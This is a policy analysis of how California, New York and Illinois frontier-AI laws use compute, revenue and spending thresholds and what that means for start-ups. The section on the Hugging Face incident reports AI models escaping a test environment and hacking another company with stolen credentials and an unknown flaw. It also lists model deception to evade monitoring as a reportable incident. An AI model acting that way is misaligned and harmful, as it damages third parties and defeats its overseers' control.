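The basic transparency report is short. It lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. Developers usually publish most of this with a new model, and the law accepts an existing document in place of a separate report. Even a 40-hour week of work on the report at $200 an hour would cost a start-up $8,000, or about 0.006% of the $140 million in compute needed to reach the threshold.

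In the heavier tier, a large developer's framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but the company must follow the framework it publishes, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. By default, it must also send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

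Only large developers face the civil penalty, and a single penalty can never exceed 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. A start-up in the lighter tier that failed to publish its transparency report would be breaking the law but would not face this penalty. The attorney general might still try to use California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. The lighter tier's easiest duty to enforce is probably the one towards whistleblowers, because employees can sue over it and recover their legal fees.

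### Which developers count, and from when

California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company that used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU guidelines generally include.

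SB 53 is less demanding than the EU rules for newcomers that build on other companies' models. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to adapt it. The adapted model is above the 10^26 threshold, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used", and the start-up has used only 1% of the threshold. On a plain reading, it has no duties. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so even extensive fine-tuning brings no duties until the start-up's own compute passes 10^26.

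The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which gives growing companies some time. For example, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations might triple its revenue every year, from $60 million in 2025 to $180 million in 2026 and $540 million in 2027. It would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028. By then it could easily afford to write a framework, and it would have had months of warning.

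The affiliate rule can remove this relief. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue was well over $500 million a year, so xAI was in the heavier tier from the law's first day, however little its AI models earned. A minority investment does not normally give control, so a start-up can raise billions from a company like Google or Amazon and still be in the lighter tier.

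### How the revenue line reached $500 million

The version of SB 53 from early July 2025 had a single tier and no revenue test. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up with no sales would have had the same duties as Google. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, proposed a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The proposed amendments also added annual independent audits from 2030.

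By September, the bill's revenue threshold had risen to $500 million and its audit requirement had been dropped, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table shows what each version meant for three hypothetical developers, all with training compute above 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Early July bill | With the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
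| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties, plus audits from 2030 | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties, plus audits from 2030 | All duties, no audits |

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped medium-sized developers, but it probably changed little at first, because few companies in 2025 had both revenue in that range and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final law left the smallest developers slightly worse off than the July amendments would have, because it placed lighter requirements on them instead of exempting them completely.

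Other late changes helped incumbents more. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and developers could submit assessments of internal-use risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Incumbents were the most certain to be covered, so they gained most from the lighter duties. The changes also made the law less of an obstacle to entry, because any newcomer that grew past $500 million would get the same terms.

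Lawmakers also dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down completely and take a set of precautions before training it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A newcomer that gives its model away can comply with SB 53 without controlling copies on other people's computers.

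### Who has published what

Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Most of the companies likely to be in the heavier tier already had some kind of framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of that month: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR compiled the list before the law applied, so it doesn't show which companies were required to have a policy.

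The list includes two start-ups, Magic and Cohere, with revenue well below $500 million. They published policies although SB 53 would not have required them to, which suggests that a start-up can write one. Following a policy under threat of penalties is harder, because a voluntary policy can be vague and a company can abandon it when money runs short.

California has no official count of developers in the lighter tier because, unlike the EU, it does not require developers to report crossing the threshold. The public may learn of a small developer only when it releases a model, and even then its transparency report may look like any other model documentation. If the developer keeps the model private, the public may never know. The lighter tier could be empty, because a company that can spend $140 million on one training run usually has large revenue or a wealthy parent company, which puts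 it in the heavier tier. This leaves only start-ups that depend on investors' money.

The threshold certainly exempts some strong competitors. Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek V3, the base of the company's 2025 models, has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run, which gives

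6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, about one-thirtieth of California's threshold. A newcomer could therefore release a model that competed with the leaders' at a much lower price and have no duties under SB 53. For entry this is a point in the law's favour, and for safety it is the usual complaint about compute thresholds.

### Incident reports and alleged breaches

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, along with whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal-use risks. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents. It will contain only anonymised totals, so it may not show whether any small developers reported incidents.

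The most specific public allegation of a breach is against an incumbent, OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied. As the dispute shows, a company in the heavier tier can get into trouble by promising more than the law requires, which gives a newcomer writing its first framework a reason to promise little. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known.

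The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law for leaving room to experiment but warned that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that large developers file even when nothing has changed. That would waste incumbents' time but would not affect start-ups, which do not have to file them.

Two assessments of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois came out in autumn 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, described SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It listed which companies to cover among the choices that would shape California's approach for years, and said the state should make sure it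 received enough information about serious incidents.

The Carnegie report is well informed, but its writers have ties to both a company the law regulates and the state government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Both reports are arguments about how to design the law. Evidence on whether it has changed any newcomer's plans would have to come from the newcomers themselves, who have little reason under the law to say anything.

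### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of the cases triggered SB 53. Many people would have expected the law to cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

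The state's explanation was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It would be easy to assume that this means the compute threshold. But the law has another threshold, for how serious an incident must be, and that one is enough to explain the result. A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

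- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

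OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category might apply. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the models escaped during a test, so whether it applies would depend on the purpose of the test and on whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely got past its barriers.

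The compute threshold could also have exempted the incident from reporting. The reporting duty covers only frontier models, so if the model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the hack would not have been reportable even if it had killed someone. OpenAI does not publish its models' training compute, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold was met. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 without changing the definition of an incident would not have made the hack clearly reportable.

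An earlier draft of the bill might have covered it. In July 2025 the definition included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", as well as any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was harmed. The definition also applied to a covered developer's smaller models. By September the bill covered only models above the compute threshold, and most categories required actual harm. The committee listed both changes among those made in response to opponents.

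Restoring the broader definition would cost newcomers very little. A report consists of the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company with ten employees could write one in an afternoon. Monitoring costs more, because a developer has to detect an event before it can report it.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August it proposed adding a monitoring requirement. Constantin reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI limited these incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The effect on entry would depend on which tier of developers the duty applied to. OpenAI has already had to build such monitoring because of the hack. A start-up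 partway through its first run above 10^26 operations would have to pay for it months before it had anything to sell, unless the legislature limited the duty to large developers.

### A lawsuit that needs no threshold

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the hack. Boone reported that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about safety, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta, who began investigating after the attack, now calls it "entirely foreseeable". The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. OpenAI says the suit singles it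 out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Public nuisance and deception claims don't depend on training compute or revenue. If Bonta wins, a start-up well below 10^26 operations, though exempt from SB 53's paperwork, could still face a similar claim after a similar accident. Giving up its profits could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

The lawsuit is relevant to market entry even though it targets an incumbent, because under nuisance law a small developer would have to guess which precautions a court would later find adequate, and would have less money than OpenAI to defend that guess. The case is only three weeks old, though, and attorneys general tend to choose defendants that can pay.

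### New definitions due by January 2027

SB 53's thresholds do not update automatically. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. As of early December, it had apparently not yet issued its report, which is separate from the safety proposals that Newsom released in November.

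The July 2025 bill would have let the attorney general change the definition directly, starting in 2027, but extending it to poorly funded developers would still have required new legislation. The final law leaves every change to the legislature. This protects newcomers from a sudden drop in the threshold, but it may also leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

The department must consider:

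- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules
- input from universities, companies, open-source developers and governments
- whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them
- how simple that is to work out
- whether outsiders can verify it

The listed criteria do not include competition, but two of them help newcomers. A start-up can plan around a rule it can apply before training, and it needs fewer lawyers to follow a simple rule. Both criteria support keeping a compute threshold and a test of the previous year's revenue, since a developer knows both figures before training. It is harder for outsiders to verify these figures, especially when incumbents train models in their own data centres.

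The law also directs the department to keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" large developers. This is a reason to raise the threshold as leading models use more compute. The instruction to consider other governments' thresholds may be a reason against raising it, because the EU's is ten times lower. California must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

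The Reason Foundation estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after 32 months a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 2.5 × 10^25, at a cost of about $35 million instead of $140 million. Keeping such models covered would require lowering the threshold, which would put duties on developers that can raise $35 million but perhaps not $140 million.

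### The November 2026 proposals

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop tougher rules and to speed up two new laws on AI auditing, which Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 lets the state accredit auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Under SB 813 an audit is relevant evidence if someone later sues the developer, though it does not settle the case. This gives well-funded companies an advantage even in a voluntary system, because they can pay for evidence that a start-up may not be able to afford.

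The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's proposals as state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

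The governor's summary calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", which read literally would include a start-up with a small model and no duties today. But the summary also says the oversight is for "powerful AI models". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, says that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A bill would have to define these terms, and the proposals' effect on market entry would depend largely on those definitions.

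Suppose meeting the standards and paying for independent tests costs $1 million per model. That is less than 1% of the compute cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations, but seven times the $140,000 compute cost of one trained with 10^23. At that price, a rule covering all AI companies would end many small projects, while the same rule with SB 53's thresholds would hardly affect them.

Several of the details that CalMatters reports would matter to newcomers above the threshold:

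- **Faster incident reports.** The deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A start-up would need someone who could investigate and report over a weekend.
- **State-assigned auditors.** Officials might choose which auditor evaluates which developer. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assignment could also help a newcomer get an auditor's time, if auditors would otherwise give priority to incumbents that bring regular work.
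- **Money for CalCompute.** SB 53 planned this public computing cluster, which would widen access to computing, but made it depend on separate funding. The proposal is to fund it with a surcharge on auditors' fees. Developers that have to hire auditors would then help pay for other newcomers' computing.

Emergency shutdowns would be hardest on a company with only one product. A strict shutdown duty could also stop a newcomer from releasing its model weights, unless the legislature limited the duty to copies the developer controls, as the last version of SB 1047 did.

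The limits on recursive self-improvement could either help or hurt smaller companies. Incumbents have the most compute to use for automated research, so a cap would restrict them first and give others time to catch up. But a start-up with 30 researchers may depend on automation to compete with a company that has thousands, and a cap that applied to everyone would take that automation away.

The present law is a weak test of either side's case because it requires so little of developers. It costs a newcomer almost nothing, and exemption from its heavier duties is worth little because those duties are cheap for an incumbent. The November proposals would make compliance more expensive. Most of the new cost would fall on large developers if the proposals used SB 53's two tiers, which would make the exemption valuable. Without tiers, companies of very different sizes would face the same fixed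 costs, which is the situation critics of SB 1047 warned about.

The legislature returns on December 7 and could take up the proposals then. Newsom is about to leave office, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with lawmakers on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic has welcomed the report's direction on independent evaluation. Moses notes that California bills normally take effect the following January. An urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. Unless lawmakers use a faster route, SB 53 as it stands will probably apply to a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations in 2027.

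## New York, Illinois and the choice of a size test

New York and Illinois have both adopted SB 53's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature first passed a bill that used training costs instead of revenue to decide which developers were large. The difference matters most to a well-funded start-up with no sales, which would have had every duty under the original bill but has only a few under the current law.

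### The bill New York passed in 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both houses in June 2025. The text of that version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million
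- a model distilled from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

A "large developer" was anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Colleges and universities did not count when they did academic research.

The $100 million total made no difference to a company that trained its models from scratch, because one qualifying model already cost that much, but it mattered for distillation. If a start-up had spent $7 million training a small model on the outputs of a rival's frontier model, the small model would have counted as a frontier model under the bill, but the start-up would not have become a large developer until it had trained 15 of them. The rival, already a large developer, would have had duties for every small model it distilled from its own frontier model for more than $5 million (about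 3.6 × 10^24 operations at $2 per H100-hour). The distillation clause would therefore have applied mostly to incumbents.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, suggests that lawmakers added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had alarmed American policymakers in January 2025. But the clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek, because it applied only if the original model had passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million and the developer of the distilled model had also reached the $100 million total.

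A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. There was no lighter tier, so a start-up that had spent $110 million on its first model would have had the same duties as Google.

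### How the bill became a copy of California's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal that repeated SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the resulting amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

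The table compares both versions with the Illinois law. The current New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
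| Who counts as large | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, affiliates included | Same as New York |
| Developers below the size line | No duties | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk | Same, plus whistleblower protections |
| Universities | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research, if in New York | No exemption |
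| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million, large developers only | Same as New York |

The rewrite helped well-funded start-ups considerably. The one with a $110 million model went from the full set of duties to filing a short report and disclosing serious incidents. The rewrite also helped incumbents, which no longer face the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and can be fined only a tenth as much. It left a few developers slightly worse off. At Clark's 2024 estimate, 10^26 operations cost only $69 million, so a company could have passed the compute threshold without meeting the old cost test. Such a company would now have the basic duties.

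Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduces the "patchwork" of state rules. Small developers also benefit, since the basic transparency report has the same contents in all three states. However, California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a start-up operating in all three has to plan for the shorter deadline.

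### Registration in New York

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share of the state's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only name holders of 50% or more. A young company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is more likely to be private, so it will usually have to disclose more about its owners than Google does.

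The law requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost but doesn't define how the shares are calculated. If administration cost $5 million a year and the state divided it equally among eight companies, each would pay $625,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $600 million in sales, and far less for a company with $300 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would remove this small disadvantage for the smaller company.

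New York and Illinois, unlike California, must publish lists of the large developers that register. The lists will show whether any young company has grown into the heavier tier, but not which start-ups are in the lighter one.

New York is still building the office that will run the system. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the hire in September. Registration opened on November 10, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the state had not named any company the law covers. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

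A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations can't be sure its duties will stay this light. The new office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. Spangler reported that Hochul also raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch".

### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. CSIS found that New York and California had considered such audits and dropped them.

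Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier-model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic.

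An audit is mostly a fixed cost, so it matters that the audit requirement starts only at $500 million in revenue. The requirement to publish a safety framework also begins in 2028. A company that becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies, but no extra time to write its framework.

Illinois's wording is less clear than New York's about start-ups that modify other companies' models. New York uses California's wording, which counts only the start-up's own compute. Illinois covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. A court would most naturally read this to mean the start-up's own compute, but someone could argue that a company is a frontier developer if it fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even then, a start-up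 with revenue below $500 million would have only the basic duties.

CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, also describes Massachusetts' S. 2630, a pending bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Michigan's H.B. 4668, at an earlier stage than the Illinois bill was, instead uses spending thresholds of $5 million of compute on a model and $100 million on all models over 12 months.

### The case for revenue

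*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), by Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, makes the fullest argument for the test these states chose. They point out that start-ups and incumbents both have to build expensive models. Investors give a start-up hundreds of millions of dollars to pay for training, so a large training bill does not show that it can also pay for lawyers and auditors. Revenue comes later, from customers, and a company can use it to hire compliance staff.

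They also argue that nobody can reliably say what a model cost, because developers increasingly build on one another's work. If one company spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, the second company's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the pre-training counts. Another example is a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained on about a million worked answers from its R1 model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, that the research behind the answers cost millions, and that all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research cost nearly $1 billion. The lowest figure may be too low, since the 6ND formula gives about $3,000 if each answer had 5,000 tokens. Even with that figure, the highest estimate is hundreds of thousands of times the lowest.

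A law can avoid this problem by specifying what to count. New York's 2025 bill counted only the compute for the final training run, at average US cloud prices. Neither that bill nor SB 1047 counted research, which weakens another of their claims, that a $100 million cost test would catch many start-ups once research is included. They estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run, so a developer whose final run cost $100 million could have spent about $1 billion in total, and few start-ups have that much.

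A developer can get around a test that counts only the final run by moving work into earlier stages. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a count that leaves out discarded branches of training and repeated computation. It recommends counting the teacher model used for distillation but leaving out open resources. Under those principles, a start-up would have reason to prefer open-weight models and public data to the outputs of a closed model.

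Appenzeller and Perault repeat the firm's 2024 argument that compute thresholds soon go out of date. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require approval for models above a billion parameters, which would now cover almost every serious developer. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the state laws. The example shows that a very low threshold soon goes out of date, but it is weak evidence of how soon a threshold of 10^26 will.

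Andreessen Horowitz's investments in AI start-ups give it a financial interest in this debate. A revenue test gives the most relief to companies that have raised a lot of money and sold very little, as many venture-backed companies have. The firm's suggested thresholds are also high. Appenzeller and Perault reject a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low and mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion as one that would separate small companies from large ones. A $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

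They do not address the main objection to a revenue test, which is that it ignores what a developer can build. A start-up with no product on sale could train one of the most capable models in the world, use it internally for a year and still count as small. A company that gives its model away to millions of users could also count as small. The exemption helps newcomers, but it removes the extra duties from developers that may have the least experience in preventing accidents.

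### The case for regulating companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan agree that compute is a poor test but would replace it with research spending. Ball later joined the White House science office. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

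They mainly argue that many risks come from how a company operates, and that a rule about individual models would miss them. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to screen employees who could sabotage its safety systems, or combine dozens of small models into a system more dangerous than any one of them. They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but they supervise a bank as a whole because its products change quickly and a failure in one part of the bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

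The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any compute threshold has to settle, such as whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or the compute a model uses if it keeps learning after release. States with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. California, New York and Illinois have limited that problem by using nearly the same wording, but their laws still leave some of these questions open.

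The authors say a high spending threshold would help newcomers by exempting smaller companies, which would reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. But Andreessen Horowitz's argument also applies here, because a start-up has to spend heavily on research to catch up, and a spending test treats that spending as a sign of size. Both proposals would therefore exempt a start-up with a $50 million budget, but only the spending test would cover one with a budget of $1.2 billion and no customers.

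Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company could divide its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that attempts by so few developers would be easy to notice. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to developers far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules.

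A spending test is also hard to apply in practice, a problem they discuss less. Research and development spending includes salaries, data and failed experiments, and their definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, human-like abilities. An incumbent with thousands of engineers would have some freedom to decide which projects fit that description, while a start-up that does nothing else would have almost none.

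### What is left of the case for compute

Compute thresholds were partly a size test from the beginning, meant to identify the "big companies that can best bear" the burden. Caputo (2025) argues that the link between compute and company size weakens as more of developers' improvements come from methods other than pre-training. A compute threshold alone also applies regardless of who the developer is. In the EU, a small start-up above the threshold has the same duties as Google.

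Unlike a revenue test, a compute threshold can apply before a developer has sold anything. The three state laws use each measure to cover the other's weakness.

### Four invented developers

The following examples use a compute cost of $140 million for 10^26 operations.

- A start-up has raised $2 billion and has no revenue. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $280 million and spends $800 million a year on AI research, training included.
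- A large company has $50 billion in revenue, mostly from other products. It trains a small model with 10^24 operations for $1.4 million and spends $200 million a year on AI research.
- A private university takes in $6 billion a year from tuition, grants and its hospital. It trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations for $7 million and spends $60 million a year on AI research.
- A distilling firm has $80 million in revenue. It spends $7 million training a model with 5 × 10^24 operations on the outputs of another company's model, which took 3 × 10^26. Its research budget is $40 million a year.

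| Developer | Compute alone (10^26 operations) | Training cost alone ($100 million) | Revenue alone ($500 million) | Research spending alone ($1 billion a year) | New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Basic duties |
| Large company | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | No duties |
| University | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | No duties |
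| Distilling firm | Exempt, unless the other company's compute counts | Exempt, unless the other company's costs count | Exempt | Exempt | No duties |

Whether the research test covers the start-up depends on how fast it spends its money. At $800 million a year it is exempt, and its funding lasts two and a half years. If it spent $1.1 billion a year to catch up with the leaders sooner, it would be covered. A threshold at that level could make a start-up hesitate to spend faster, though probably only if the duties were expensive.

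A revenue test alone gives the strangest results, because it covers the large company and the university, whose models are unremarkable, and exempts the only developer with a frontier model. Few people propose such a test for frontier rules, and the state laws avoid the problem by applying the compute test first.

The state laws would not apply to the university unless its model were 20 times larger. If it used donated chips to pass 10^26 operations, its obligations under New York law would depend on its location. New York would exempt academic research by a university in the state, but not by one in Massachusetts whose model also operated in New York. Illinois has no such exemption, so the university could count as a large developer because of its hospital's income and need an annual audit. A public university might not be covered, because the Illinois law defines a "person" by listing private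 parties and "any other nongovernmental organization".

The distilling firm is in the best position of the four. Its product may be close to the original, yet no test covers the firm unless the law counts what another company spent. Counting that company's $420 million would make a firm with $80 million in revenue look like one of the largest developers in the market. New York's abandoned clause was drafted more carefully. It would have covered the distilled model but still exempted this firm.

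How a law treats the start-up also depends on how it combines its tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that lawmakers could require both a model above 10^26 operations and a certain level of spending. New York and Illinois already require both compute and revenue for the heavier duties, so adding spending as a third condition would exempt more companies. Making spending an alternative to revenue would cover more. A developer above 10^26 would count as large if it had either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, and the start-up would move into the heavier tier as soon as it spent enough to compete with the leaders.

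## The 2026 proposal to lower the US line to 10^25

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), proposes a federal law with this kind of either-or size test, but with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed his appeal to Congress on November 30. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected the same day that such a low threshold would burden small developers. His objection is strong against a 10^25 threshold on its own but much weaker against the rule Anthropic proposed in June.

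### What Anthropic proposed

The framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It has no lighter tier for smaller companies. The hypothetical start-up with a $280 million model, no revenue and an $800 million research budget has basic duties in New York and Illinois but would have none under Anthropic's framework.

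Covered developers would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that they comply with it
- publish a report every six months on the risks their models pose
- publish a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) when they release a model that is materially more capable or less well safeguarded than earlier ones
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted risk reports, and let the evaluator publish a review
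- run a security programme, test their own defences and tell the government what they find
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Anthropic also wants some way to block models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, but offers several options instead of choosing one. Under one option, a government agency would have to go to court to stop a release.

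These duties go well beyond SB 53, under which a developer mostly assesses itself. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei argued in June for "more serious and binding regulation" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. Most of the added cost is fixed, so which companies the law covers matters more here than under SB 53.

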